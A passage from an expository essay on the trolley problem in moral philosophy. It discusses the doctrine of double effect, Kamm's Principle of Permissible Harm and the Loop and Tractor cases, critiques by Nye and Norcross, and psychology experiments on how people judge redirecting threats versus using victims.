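Her proposal matches most people's judgements, but she admitted that she could not see clearly why people should have special permission to redirect an existing danger. Nye rejects proposals of this type in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*. To him, it seems as irrelevant as the victim's skin colour whether the thing that kills the one is the same thing that would have killed the five. He trusts the judgement about the Gas Case more than the judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley, so he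 treats the first as evidence against the second. He suspects that we approve of turning the trolley because we notice the rescue more than the harm.

### The driver who wants his enemy dead

Suppose the driver turns the trolley only to kill the workman on the spur, who is his enemy. This driver intends the death, so he fails the second condition. But the trolley takes the same route as before, and the same five people survive. Kamm thinks he is still permitted to turn it. A bystander who knew his motive would have no reason to stop him and let five people die.

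According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon and others conclude that intentions are usually relevant to judging how someone reasoned rather than whether his act is permissible. On this view, the hateful driver is a bad man doing something permissible. That is the natural way to describe him, but it means the doctrine no longer works as a test of permissibility.

Nye supports the objection with a case in which a rescuer can save either five swimmers or a sixth, who is his rival. Mind-readers promise to save a child as well if he leaves the rival to drown partly because he wants the rival dead. If he can choose his intentions but refuses the offer, the child dies so that he can avoid a bad motive, and Nye thinks the child's parents would rightly find this monstrous.

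Nye keeps the doctrine, though, because he thinks a bare rule against killing has the same fault. Suppose you see a man called Alastair creeping up behind the large man on the bridge to push him in front of the trolley, and you could shout a warning. A bare rule against killing would allow you to keep quiet and be glad that the five survive. Nye thinks you must shout, even if the thing about to push the man were a robot or a moving steel rod. By keeping quiet you would save the five at the man's expense, even though you never touched him.

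He solves this by applying the doctrine to who benefits at whose expense, regardless of motive. A benefit that comes at another person's expense counts less in favour of an act, or not at all. The driver may turn the trolley even if he hates the enemy it will kill, because saving the five does not depend on the enemy's death.

Nye's view avoids a mistake that made similar earlier proposals look absurd. Suppose a rescuer can save either two swimmers or one, and if the one drowns, surgeons will use his organs to save three patients. If harming someone for others' benefit were itself a reason against an act, the benefit to the three patients could make it wrong to save the two swimmers. On Nye's view, the patients' survival just counts less in favor of saving the two, or not at all, so the rescuer may still save them.

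### How close is too close?

Even an agent with ordinary motives raises a problem for the doctrine. The person who pushes the large man off the footbridge needs his body to stop the trolley, but does not need him to die. The plan would still have worked if he got up unhurt. Nye points out that he might also die in hospital, hours after the five were safe. Similarly, the surgeon needs the young man's organs, and could say that he would be delighted if the young man somehow survived without them. If people intend only what their plans strictly require, neither agent intends to kill, and the doctrine no longer condemns them. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that defining intended means this narrowly would make the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

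Foot had seen the problem. In a story she borrowed, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. She imagines them saying they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Nobody would accept this excuse. The natural answer is that blowing a man to pieces is so close to killing him that anyone who intends one intends the other. But Foot asked how close two things must be for this to follow, and no answer has won general acceptance. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the question harder by imagining a terror bomber who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over.

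In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) calls harmful agency direct when the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves the agent's purpose, and the victim is harmed as a result. The agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement, or if the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. Quinn proposed this distinction to replace the question of whether the agent intends the death.

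This distinction fits the main cases. The person on the footbridge wants the man to be in the trolley's path, and being there kills him. The surgeon wants to remove the young man's organs, and removing them kills him. Both are cases of direct agency, whether or not anyone wants a death. Turning the trolley is indirect agency because the bystander has no use for the workman. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, because the agent harms the victim and also presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) builds a secular defence of the doctrine on the same distinction.

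In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) argue that the problem of closeness comes back in another form. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but Sam is in the way. Jack gets Sam to leave by lying about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers racing nearby will hit him. Sam dies on the way. His death looks like a side effect, since Jack only wanted him out of the library. But Jack deliberately involved Sam in a journey that served Jack's purpose and killed Sam, so Quinn has to count the harm as direct.

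Quinn could tighten the definition by requiring the harm to come from the very aspect of the involvement that was useful. Jack needed Sam to be absent and could have sent him anywhere, so Jack's agency would then be indirect. But the agency of Bennett's bomber would also be indirect, because he needed only the appearance of death. To classify the bomber's agency as direct and Jack's as indirect, Quinn would have to say how closely the useful part of the plan must be connected with the harm.

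Fischer and colleagues also doubt that the distinction matters morally. Someone could save valuable books from a bomb either by sending Mary, who doesn't know about it, to carry it away, or by carrying it himself to the table where she is working and leaving it there. By Quinn's definition, only the first is direct agency, yet Fischer and colleagues think the two acts are equally hard to justify. This example is less convincing than Jack's because Quinn claimed only that direct agency is harder to justify, and killing someone to save books is so far from justifiable that a difference of degree would be hard to notice. A fairer test would put enough lives at stake to make it hard to decide whether the indirect killing is justified.

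When it is unclear what someone intends, moral opinion can also influence whether we classify a death as intended or as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people may be inclined to say that he killed the workman intentionally, though they would call the same death a side effect if he had been saving five people. In both cases, the workman's death does nothing to help the man achieve his goal. If we call a death intended because we already disapprove of the act, we cannot then give the intention as our reason for disapproving.

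### The consequentialist view

Consequentialists think that neither distinction matters in itself. To them, the one death is equally bad whether a push or a lever causes it, and the five deaths are just as bad if someone merely allowed them. The reasoning that supports turning the trolley therefore also supports pushing the man.

Consequentialists can still take intentions into account. Someone who aims at a death, like Foot's judge, is more likely to cause it than someone who would be happy to see the victim escape, like the tram driver. Nye, who is not defending consequentialism, adds that in real life people who harm others as a means are less likely to achieve any good by it. We might have learned to condemn such acts for these reasons, and then come to feel the same way about stories in which the reasons don't apply.

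A consequentialist also has to say that sending Foot's distant strangers poisoned food is no worse in itself than letting them starve. Foot gave a harder example, in which a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. If only the amount of suffering counts, anyone can give us a duty to do something terrible by credibly threatening to do something worse. The consequentialist can reply that giving in would encourage more threats. But if the tyrant will never make another threat, the consequentialist has to say that we should torture the one person.

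Foot once thought that only double effect could block this conclusion, but she later decided that the stricter duty not to injure people could block it too. Rejecting the doctrine therefore doesn't make someone a consequentialist, and many of its critics are not. Kamm, for example, rejects both the doctrine and Thomson's later explanation but still holds that the surgeon may not operate. She thinks both the driver and the bystander may turn the trolley, but neither may topple the man or set off the bomb, so what matters in her view is how the one person comes to die.

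## Whether the death comes before or after the rescue in the causal order

If what matters is how the one person comes to die, a theory has to say which ways are acceptable. Thomson suggested in 2008 that people approve of the bystander because he merely turns a trolley, whereas pushing a man is a far more drastic assault. Kamm answers with the Two Trolleys Case, in which a trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can save them only by turning a second trolley, which would otherwise hurt nobody, so that it knocks the first off course. On its way to the first trolley, the second will run over someone else. This bystander also merely turns a trolley, but Kamm doubts that people would approve.

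One difference is that in the Switch Case the same trolley threatens everybody, and would hit the one just as it would have hit the five. Kamm thinks this explanation is too narrow because of the Lazy Susan Case. Five people are on a large swivel table in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. A bystander can turn the table to carry them out of the way, but their arrival will dislodge rocks that kill someone nearby. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table, even though the rocks never threatened the five. In another version, moving the five pushes someone else into the trolley. If that is permissible too, the objection to toppling a man from a bridge cannot simply be that it puts him in front of a trolley.

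On her account, the death in both the Switch and Lazy Susan Cases follows from the five being out of danger. On the footbridge, the five are out of danger only because the trolley has hit the man.

### The Principle of Permissible Harm

Kamm calls the rule she drew from such cases the Principle of Permissible Harm. It concerns harm to innocent people who threaten nobody, where the good at stake is greater than the harm. In outline:

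1. An act may be permissible if the greater good, or a component of it, causes the harm.
2. An act may also be permissible if the harm comes from a means that has the greater good, or a component of it, as its "noncausal flip side".
3. An act is impermissible if a mere means to the greater good directly causes the harm.
4. An act is impermissible if a mere means causes a harm that is itself a mere means to the greater good.

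A mere means, such as a gas or a bomb, brings about the good without being part of it. It causes harm directly if the thing the agent introduces does the damage, however many steps that takes, and indirectly if it only sets off something that was already there.

Kamm does not sort her cases into a table. The three groups below are a reconstruction from her text.

| Place of the harm | Case | What kills the one | Kamm's judgement |
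|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream of the rescue | Switch Case | the trolley as it moves away from the five | permissible |
| Downstream of the rescue | Lazy Susan Case | rocks that the five dislodge on reaching safety | permissible |
| Upstream of the rescue | Footbridge Case | the collision that stops the trolley | impermissible |
| Upstream of the rescue | Transplant Case | the removal of the organs that the five need | impermissible |
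| Separate effect of the means | Gas Case | fumes from making the gas that cures the five | impermissible |
| Separate effect of the means | Two Trolleys Case | the second trolley, before it reaches the first | impermissible |

The last two rows show how this principle differs from double effect, which cannot be used to distinguish the Gas Case from the Switch Case. Kamm distinguishes them without appealing to anyone's intentions.

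Her principle can also repair the argument from odds, which seemed to justify killing a healthy person for organs as well as turning a trolley. Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Guido Pincione that combines the two. Pincione holds that the bystander may turn the trolley because the policy gives everyone the best chance beforehand and because the harm occurs in the right causal order. Killing the healthy person for organs would fail the second condition.

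Kamm doubts that meeting both conditions is enough. She varies her life-support case, in which a trolley is heading for eight people. The bystander now chooses between killing one person and sending the trolley onto an empty road, where it will block his only route to five others he could save. Killing the one could give everyone better odds in advance, and the causal order would be the same as in the Switch Case. She still thinks he should send the trolley onto the road, because keeping open a way to save people does not justify killing someone in the way that saving people directly can.

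### Moving away and being free

Kamm's argument depends on the claim about flip sides. She holds that when nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away is the same thing as their being free of it, rather than a cause of it. If turning the trolley were, as it first appears, a means that saves five people and kills one as a separate effect, just as the gas does, the Switch Case would belong in the third group, with the cases she condemns.

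When a man dies, his wife becomes a widow at that moment, even if she is on another continent. No process has to travel from him to her, because her becoming a widow consists in his dying. In the Two Trolleys Case, by contrast, the second trolley's movement does not in itself make anyone safe. That trolley still has to hit the first one, and the five people's being free of the first trolley consists only in its departure.

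Kamm claims that the rescue is the flip side of the trolley's turning. Pincione sometimes wrote as if it were the flip side of throwing the switch, and Kamm corrects him. Throwing the switch causes the trolley to turn, so its relation to the rescue is an ordinary causal one. This doesn't weaken her argument, because the trolley runs over the workman, not the switch.

Nye (2014) objects in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* that the trolley's turning and the survival of the five cannot be the same event. The turning is over in a moment and takes place on a piece of track some way off, while the survival starts later, lasts for years, and takes place wherever the five go.

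Kamm answers the part about time by saying that, strictly, the flip side of the trolley's moving away is only the first instant in which the five are unthreatened. That instant is a component of the longer life that makes their survival a greater good, and nobody should turn the trolley if the five would live only for that instant. The difference in place is not a serious problem either, as the widow example shows. But being a widow consists only in standing in a certain relation to a dead man, while being alive is more than standing in a certain relation to a trolley. It is plausible that the trolley's absence constitutes the five's being free of the trolley. It is much harder to accept that it constitutes any part of their being alive, and Kamm's principle needs something close to that.

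The consequentialist Norcross (2008) attacks the same step in *Off Her Trolley?*, noting that on some widely held accounts of causation, turning the trolley plainly does cause the five to be saved. He also points out that the trolley's departure amounts to safety only because we assume it will stay on its new track. So he imagines a machine that, once the surgeon has pressed its start button, nobody can stop and is certain to put the young man's organs into the five patients. Given that guarantee, he asks why we shouldn't say that removing the organs constitutes the patients' being free of organ failure.

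The natural reply is that even a guaranteed process has steps left to complete. After the machine removes the organs, it still has to sew them into the patients, and the organs have to start working, whereas nothing more needs to happen to the five once the trolley has turned. This answers Norcross's example, but Kamm must then find the exact point at which a good has arrived, and people can disagree about that outside simple stories. Pincione hoped to show that a state may tax the rich to protect others from a recession, by treating the subsidies as the flip side of a measure that also brings in the taxes. Kamm replies that a subsidy law only causes people to be better off, since they gain nothing until they have the money. The taxes then resemble the harm from a bomb that knocks the trolley aside.

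### A track that curves back

In Thomson's Loop Case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track behind the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit one person on the side track and stop. If that person were not there, the trolley would continue round the loop and kill the five from the other side. The death is therefore as necessary to the rescue as it is in the footbridge case, yet Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley, and Kamm agrees.

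Kamm fits the case into her principle by dividing the danger in two. The five first face a trolley coming from the front. When the bystander turns it, he removes that danger but creates a second, since the trolley can now reach them from behind. Apart from this new danger, nothing threatens the five any longer, and Kamm calls this state the "structural equivalent" of the greater good. The collision keeps this state from being undone but does not produce it. The harm therefore comes causally after one part of the rescue and before the rest, and she describes her principle as "downstreamish" to allow for this.

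The bystander would not be permitted to give the trolley an extra push if it needed one to reach the person on the loop. The push would do nothing to get the trolley away from the five, and its only use would be to make the trolley hit somebody.

In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, Kamm said that people are often surprised by their own answer to the Loop Case. They believe that nobody may use a person as a mere means, but also that the bystander may turn the trolley. She suggested that these beliefs are compatible. The bystander turns the trolley to stop it hitting the five from the front. He does so only *because* it will then hit the one, since turning it would otherwise be pointless, but he need not do it *in order* to hit him.

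In Kamm's wartime parallel, pilots bomb a munitions factory, and the explosion kills some children nearby. The raid is worthwhile only because the grieving parents won't be able to rebuild the factory quickly. She thinks the pilots can count on this effect without intending it, provided they do nothing beyond what destroying the factory requires. Her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics* develops the idea into a Doctrine of Triple Effect, as a successor to double effect.

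Whether the bystander may turn the trolley in the Loop Case may depend on where the main track leads after the five, which the usual story leaves out. In *Two looping trolley scenarios*, Pruss (2023) distinguishes two layouts. In the symmetric one, the main track also loops round to the one person, so the five are shielding him just as he could shield them. All six are already in the trolley's path, and turning it only changes the order in which it would reach them. In the asymmetric layout, the main track runs on harmlessly past the five, and the one is in no danger until somebody turns the trolley. Pruss suggests that turning it is permissible in the first layout but no better than pushing a bystander in front of it in the second. Kamm's reasoning gives the same answer for both, since in each the turned trolley heads away from the five and then comes back. If Pruss is right, Kamm has overlooked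 a difference that matters, and people who disagree about the Loop Case may be picturing different tracks.

Norcross agrees that the bystander may turn the trolley but finds Kamm's explanation contrived. He asks why, if being hit from the front and being hit from behind are separate problems, being hit at different speeds should not be too. In his example there is no side track, but a large man is about to cross the line and will get across before the trolley reaches him. A bystander could speed up the trolley so that it hits him and stops short of the five. This removes the problem of the five being hit at the original speed and creates the new problem of their being hit at a higher speed, which the collision then removes. Kamm's way of counting problems seems to allow this, but Norcross suspects that most people who accept side constraints would not.

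Kamm could answer that the two dangers in the Loop Case are distinct because they depend on different stretches of track. Without the connecting track behind them, the five would be safe as soon as the trolley turned. Speeding up the trolley never makes them safe in that way. But this answer relies on the layout of the track, and a sceptic can still say that the five face only one danger, which is that a trolley is going to kill them.

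### The two Tractor Cases

Kamm uses another case to show the limit of what is permitted in the loop. A tractor, as well as the trolley, is about to kill the five people. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit one person, and this will also stop the tractor. She thinks the bystander may not be permitted to turn it. Because the tractor was coming anyway, turning the trolley does not yet give the five anything equivalent to safety. The harm to the one person has to produce their safety, whereas in the loop it only has to preserve it.

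Norcross finds this contrast absurd. He first supposes that in the Switch Case the trolley severs the workman's head, which rolls down a slope. This can't affect whether the bystander may turn the trolley. He then supposes that a tractor is also heading for the five and that the rolling head will stop it. If this makes turning the trolley impermissible, he says, then it is all right to decapitate someone only so long as it does no good.

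The tractor changes more than Norcross acknowledges. Before it appears, the five will live even if the workman jumps clear. Once it appears, they will live only if the trolley hits him, so their survival can be a reason to turn the trolley only if his death is part of what saves them. This reply would be enough for someone defending a simple ban on using people, but not for Kamm, because the death is just as necessary in the Loop Case, where she permits it. Her verdicts therefore depend entirely on the slight difference between preserving the five's safety and producing it.

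Kamm admits that her principle gives the wrong answer in Tractor Case II. The trolley and the tractor are both heading for the five as before, but now the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and the switch stops the tractor. The trolley also kills one person, whose death plays no part in the rescue. Turning the trolley seems permissible. But its moving away only causes the five to be safe, by way of the switch. It does not constitute even part of their safety, because the tractor is still heading for them when the trolley moves away. The principle therefore counts the trolley's moving away as a mere means that directly kills someone, and forbids turning it.

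Kamm recognises that this problem arises whenever people face two dangers, because removing one does not yet save anybody, even if somebody else is about to deal harmlessly with the other. She therefore weakens the principle. If the death is a mere side effect, or only preserves what the rescuer has already achieved, it is enough that removing one threat causes the death. If the death has to produce the rescue, it must still come from something that already contains part of the good. This amendment gets the Tractor Cases right, but it gives up some of the principle's original appeal, which was that the harm comes from the good already achieved.

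### Productive purity, and a doubt about germs

*Intricate Ethics* had already replaced the Principle of Permissible Harm with a more elaborate Doctrine of Productive Purity, which also absorbed the Doctrine of Triple Effect. In the 2013 lecture, Kamm returned to a version of the older principle to present the main ideas. Her chapter *Non-consequentialism in light of the trolley problem* (2023) defends the doctrine as seven principles, which share the idea that a harm may be justified by what *produces* it, whereas a consequentialist justifies a harm by the good it produces. The chapter also contrasts the doctrine with threshold deontology, the view that a ban on harming people no longer holds once enough is at stake.

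Between the lecture and the chapter, Kamm raised a doubt about the cases she had started from. She had compared Foot's Gas Case with one in which five patients are cured by a treatment that itself harms no one, but their normal breathing then moves germs that kill another person. Using the gas seemed wrong and curing the patients seemed permissible, so she had concluded that a good may permissibly cause a harm that a mere means to it may not. But the cases also differ in how the person dies. The fumes kill by themselves, while the patients' breath kills only by moving germs that were already there. Testing these two differences separately requires four cases.

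| What leads to the death | It kills by itself | It moves germs that were already there |
|---|---|---|
| The gas, a mere means | impermissible | probably permissible |
| The patients' recovery, the good itself | the case that decides | permissible |

For the lower left cell, Kamm imagines six people in a space so cramped that when five of them recover, their expanding chests press on the sixth and he cannot breathe. If curing the five is still permissible, her principle stands. If it isn't, our judgment about the case with germs may have depended entirely on the germs, and it would be doubtful whether it matters that the good itself, rather than a mere means to it, causes the death.

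### Substituting and subordinating

A principle that only fitted people's judgements about trolleys would not explain why anyone should obey it. Kamm tentatively offers a reason, as a hypothesis. In the permissible cases, one person is *substituted* for the others, as when the workman on the spur takes the five's place in the trolley's path. In the impermissible cases, one person is *subordinated* to the others. The man on the bridge is used as a device for stopping trolleys, and the victim of the second trolley is treated as mattering less than the use of a vehicle that happens to help others. Kamm thinks these relations reflect a person's status.

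On this view, permissibility depends mainly on the relations among the victims, and only secondarily on the agent's relation to them. Kamm gives a driver three options. He can let his trolley kill five people, turn it onto a bridge, where it will knock two others to their deaths, or press a button that drops one man in front of it. If his only duty were to minimise the number he kills, he would have to drop the one man. Kamm thinks it may be permissible to turn the trolley and kill two even if it is impermissible to drop the one. The relations among the victims would be the same if a bystander made the choice, so she sees no reason to permit the driver but not the bystander to turn the trolley, even if only the driver has a duty to act.

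Kamm also considers what people in danger may do to save themselves. Suppose a trolley is heading for one man, with five others behind him. Kamm thinks he may duck or run, even though the five will then die. He may even move to a safe place where his arrival will bring rocks down on five people elsewhere. But he may not blow up the trolley if the blast will kill five. His survival is the *lesser* good, so a gain in numbers can't explain why he may do some of these things and not others. If she is right, the distinction between causal routes matters even when the aim is not to save more lives. A bystander with no ties to anyone has less freedom. He may not help the one man to a safe place if the rocks will kill five, though he may help the five if the rocks will kill one.

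Respect for a person's status does not always rule out using him. Kamm imagines a bystander who is about to turn the trolley onto a man, which is permissible even though it will kill him. At the last moment, the bystander becomes able to topple the same man in front of the trolley instead, which would stop it and only paralyse his legs. Toppling him would have been wrong as a first resort, but it becomes permissible, and perhaps the only permissible way to save the five, as a replacement for killing him.

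The contrast between substitution and subordination doesn't cover all the cases it should. Nye observes that the workman on the spur takes the place of the five because the same trolley threatens him, but in the Lazy Susan Case, different things threaten the one and the five. Subordination also misses some cases if it means occupying a position defined by one's usefulness. In one of Foot's later examples, rescuers can reach five drowning swimmers only by driving over a man who is trapped on the road. He is of no use to anybody, yet driving over him seems wrong.

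*Intricate Ethics* extends the notion of subordination to a case in which a trolley is about to destroy a tool that could save many lives, and someone could turn the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. Kamm thinks this would be wrong, because the many would be passing their importance to an object and raising it above a person. Norcross replies that the one person does the same in reverse. If he were not on the track, people would turn the trolley to save the tool even for a minor enjoyment, so his presence also changes what people may do for the tool. Nye adds that whenever somebody saves five people instead of one, the importance of the five passes to whatever saves them. He concludes that we can call the victim subordinated only after deciding that the act wrongs him, so calling him subordinated cannot explain why it does.

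### Whether the route should matter

Kamm warned her audience that work on the trolley problem proceeds by proposing a principle, finding a counterexample, and proposing another principle. This method depends on reliable judgements about cases. Kamm relies on her own and advises her readers to consult theirs rather than surveys. She told Voorhoeve that she has no considered judgement about a case until she has pictured it in detail.

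Norcross reports that he could find nobody who shared some of the judgements Kamm relies on. In one example, someone has turned a trolley away from five people and towards three, and can now turn it again, towards one. Everyone Norcross asked said that he may. Kamm said that he may not, partly because a single redirection at the start could not have sent the trolley towards the one person. Norcross asks whether the second turn would become permissible if someone tied the two levers together.

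He also reports trying a case of the philosopher Peter Unger's on his students. A trolley is heading for six people, and one way to stop it is to steer a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. When the story included two further options, one that would kill three people and one that would kill two, between 75 and 85 per cent of the students said that steering the man was at least permissible. When other students considered the case without those options, between 65 and 75 per cent in all but one class said that only doing nothing was permissible. Yet all the students agreed that the extra options made no moral difference. Classroom votes are rough evidence, but these are a particular problem for Kamm. If adding irrelevant options can reverse the judgement about sacrificing a man, judgements about the far subtler contrast between a loop and a tractor are unlikely to be reliable.

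Norcross's deeper complaint, which does not depend on what his students think, is that distinguishing between means and side effects amounts to "fetishizing certain causal processes" at the expense of how people actually fare. In his example, a missile can save a great many people from a meteor if someone presses its launch button. One scientist in the launch room lies dead against the desk, and another is unconscious. A general can throw in a grenade whose blast will push the body onto the button, but the vibrations will bring down part of the roof and kill the unconscious man. His death seems to be a side effect until the general learns that a safety device had blocked the launch for as long as anyone in the room was alive. That makes the death a means, so under this distinction, whether it is right to save all those people depends on how the launch system was wired.

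Norcross admits that he has no conclusive argument. A non-consequentialist can say that caring about the wiring is no odder than caring whether a healthy man's organs are the ones a surgeon needs, and most people do care about that. Norcross doesn't, because he sees nothing wrong in principle with the operation, so his objection will persuade mainly those who are willing to accept that view.

Nye tries to show that everyone should treat the Switch and Transplant Cases alike. He changes one into the other in eleven steps, each of which he considers obviously irrelevant. In the essay defending his own version of double effect, he also dismisses two factors that Kamm considers important: how directly something harmed the victim and whether it was already in the victim's surroundings.

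If turning the trolley is permissible and operating is wrong, the eleven steps between them must add up to the whole difference, so at least one step must account for an eleventh of it or more. Nye thinks that avoiding the feature added at any one step could never justify exposing someone to an extra one-in-eleven chance of death, or taking seven years from a person with seventy-seven left to live. He also denies that this is the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. He says eleven steps are too few for that, and nothing in them varies continuously.

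The addition is sound, since the differences between neighbouring cases must add up to the difference between the first and the last. The test is easier to dispute. It involves taking a causal feature out of its setting and considering how much it would matter in a choice between more and less harmful ways of doing good. Kamm has long held that a feature can matter in one setting and not in another, and her treatment of the Loop and Tractor Cases depends on this view. But she must then explain why the feature matters where it does, and substitution and subordination do not yet explain this.

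Proving that the two cases are equivalent would not show whether both acts are permissible or both are wrong. Norcross would permit both. Nye sees reasons to believe in constraints on harming people and thinks they apply as strictly to side effects as to intended harm, which counts against turning the trolley. Unger proposed that we approve of turning it because we see everyone on the tracks as sharing one problem, and he trusted the judgements we make when we group people this way. Nye objects that Unger never argued for that trust or considered that the approval might be the mistake.

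## What experiments show about people's judgements

Unger and Nye both explained people's approval of turning the trolley by guessing at what people notice. Psychologists can test such guesses by changing one feature of a story and asking different people to judge each version.

### Acting on the threat or on the victim

In *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) suspected that people care whether an act redirects the threat or moves the victim. They wrote two versions of each of four stories, with the same numbers of people saved and harmed in both, so anyone who looks only at the outcome should judge the two versions alike.

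| Threat | Harm if nobody acts | Acting on the threat | Acting on the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | hits a bus with 10 passengers | divert it to a side track, where it hits a bus with 2 | push a bus with 2 passengers onto the track in place of the other bus |
| Bomb | kills 9 restaurant guests | throw it onto the patio, where it kills 1 guest | throw 1 guest onto it |
| Virus | paralyses 4 patients | redirect it through the ventilation to a room with 1 patient | take bone marrow from 1 patient, which paralyses that patient |
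| Torpedo | hits a boat with 6 soldiers | destroy it by remote control, which sinks a submarine with 3 | order 3 soldiers to steer their boat into its path |

Fifty-six students at the University of Göttingen rated whether someone should carry out the proposed act, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). Each student read either the versions about acting on the threat or those about acting on the victims. In all four stories, students tended to recommend acting on the threat and to advise against acting on the victims. Overall, the two groups' average ratings were 1.71 standard deviations apart (*d* = 1.71). Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect.

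The stories do not isolate this feature perfectly. Taking bone marrow is surgery on someone who has not consented, and throwing a guest onto a bomb is an assault. Waldmann and Dieterich concede that the bomb versions also differ in how close the agent is to the victim, but they reply that this distance did not vary in the other stories, where the results were virtually identical.

The agent who moves the victims also uses them as a means, so the students might have been objecting to using the victims rather than to moving them. The second experiment separated these two explanations with a version of the train story modelled on Thomson's Loop Case, in which the bus with two people in it stops the train. The agent uses those two people but acts only on the train. The researchers gave 123 new students one version each, with a diagram.

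| Version of the train story | Students | Average rating (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train; harm to the two is a side effect | 41 | 4.85 |
| Divert the train onto a loop; harm to the two is a means | 42 | 4.74 |
| Push the bus with the two onto the track; harm is a means | 40 | 3.73 |

These students rated the loop a full point higher than the pushed bus, and almost the same as the ordinary side track. If they had been following the doctrine of double effect, they would have rated the loop about as low as the bus. Whether the victims served as a means made no detectable difference to their ratings as long as the agent acted on the train.

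This result doesn't show that people are indifferent to using others. Waldmann and Dieterich point out that moving victims into danger is a special case of using them, so people may object to only some ways of using a person. The ratings also varied between experiments. Students in the second experiment leaned slightly towards pushing the bus, although the earlier students had advised against it. Only the gap between the ratings for acting on the train and acting on the bus appeared in both experiments.

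In a similar study, Marc Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman had instead found that approval of the loop fell between approval of the other two versions. Waldmann and Dieterich attribute the difference to the wording. Readers of the loop version first learned that a heavy object on the side track would slow the trolley, and then that the object was a man. This description, which the side-effect version lacked, may have made the man's death in the loop more vivid.

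### Where attention goes

To explain their results, Waldmann and Dieterich suggest that people judge an act by focusing on whatever it directly affects and comparing what would happen along that thing's path with and without the act. If someone turns a trolley, people compare the five it would have killed with the one it will kill, which favours turning it. If someone instead pushes a bus with one passenger onto the track, people compare the passenger's survival with his death. That comparison leaves out the five, whom people still know about but give less weight. Waldmann and Dieterich call this "intervention myopia".

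The hypothesis also fits an older experiment by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron, in which a missile is heading for an airliner. People preferred moving the airliner behind a private jet to moving the jet into the missile's path, although the missile destroys the jet either way. According to the hypothesis, people focus on whichever plane is moved, so moving the airliner looks like a rescue and moving the jet looks like a killing.

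The attention hypothesis would lead to several of the same judgements as Kamm's. In the Lazy Susan Case, the bystander moves the five people, whose prospects improve, and Kamm approves. In the Two Trolleys Case, he moves a trolley that would otherwise have hurt nobody, so attention falls on the person it kills, and Kamm disapproves. Her principle about causal order also fits both judgements, so sharing them is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

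The two Göttingen experiments, however, measured approval, not attention. They also made the people in the background hard to overlook. Each story in the first experiment ended by telling readers that either the larger or the smaller group would suffer, and each story in the second came with a picture of both options, yet the gap remained. Readers may have noticed these reminders but given them little weight, in which case something other than forgetting the five has to explain why.

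A single approval rating cannot show whether people are more averse to harming the one or less concerned to save the five, because either change lowers approval. A better test would measure the two separately. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* proposes that a more personal way of killing might strengthen people's aversion to the harm, weaken their wish to help the larger group, or do both. If Waldmann and Dieterich are right, moving a victim should weaken the wish to help, whereas if people are applying a side constraint, it should mainly strengthen the aversion.

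### Physical force and intention

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) examined whether people judge an action differently when the agent uses personal force. By their definition, an agent uses personal force when his own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim, as in pushing someone by hand or with a pole. Firing a gun doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet.

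Researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions of the Footbridge Case. A bystander could push a workman off the bridge with his hands, push him with a pole, drop him through a trapdoor using a nearby switch, or do so using a distant switch. People rated using the pole no more acceptable than using bare hands, and using the distant switch no more acceptable than using the near one, so neither touching the victim nor standing close to him made a detectable difference. But they rated using the pole less acceptable than using the nearby switch (*d* = 0.40), which suggests that force mattered.

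Another group judged a story about a speedboat that can reach five drowning swimmers only if a passenger who cannot swim goes overboard. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), pushing him by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off 3.3. Removing the push made the act more acceptable, but its average rating was still below permissible. Kamm, by contrast, had seen no difference between the push and her push-button version of the Footbridge Case.

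Greene and colleagues then varied force and intention together. In one of two versions of the Loop Case, a heavy weight behind the victim stopped the trolley, so his death became a side effect. In two other stories, a man stood on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that would turn the trolley. In one, Joe knocked him off by running into him on the way to the switch, and in the other, Joe deliberately pushed him aside. Only the deliberate push scored significantly lower than the rest. As in Göttingen, it made no difference whether the man on the loop died as a means or a side effect.

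People seemed to mind the combination of force and intention. To see whether this held more widely, the researchers reanalysed earlier ratings of 19 stories, which used the same scale as the speedboat ratings.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |

Force lowered approval only when the harm was a means. Intention mattered whether or not the agent used force, with a gap of 1.61 points when he did and 0.67 when he did not. The smaller gap is still statistically significant, so over a wider range of stories, people do distinguish means from side effects even when no one gets pushed, though less strongly. This counts against concluding from the loop stories that they ignore the difference in such cases.

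The collision on the footbridge is also hard to explain with Waldmann and Dieterich's hypothesis. Joe's run changes the victim's path and not the trolley's, so attention should fall on the victim and lower approval, but approval was not lower. Greene and colleagues suggest reading the hypothesis as covering only acts that move the victim intentionally. But that brings back intention, which attention was supposed to replace.

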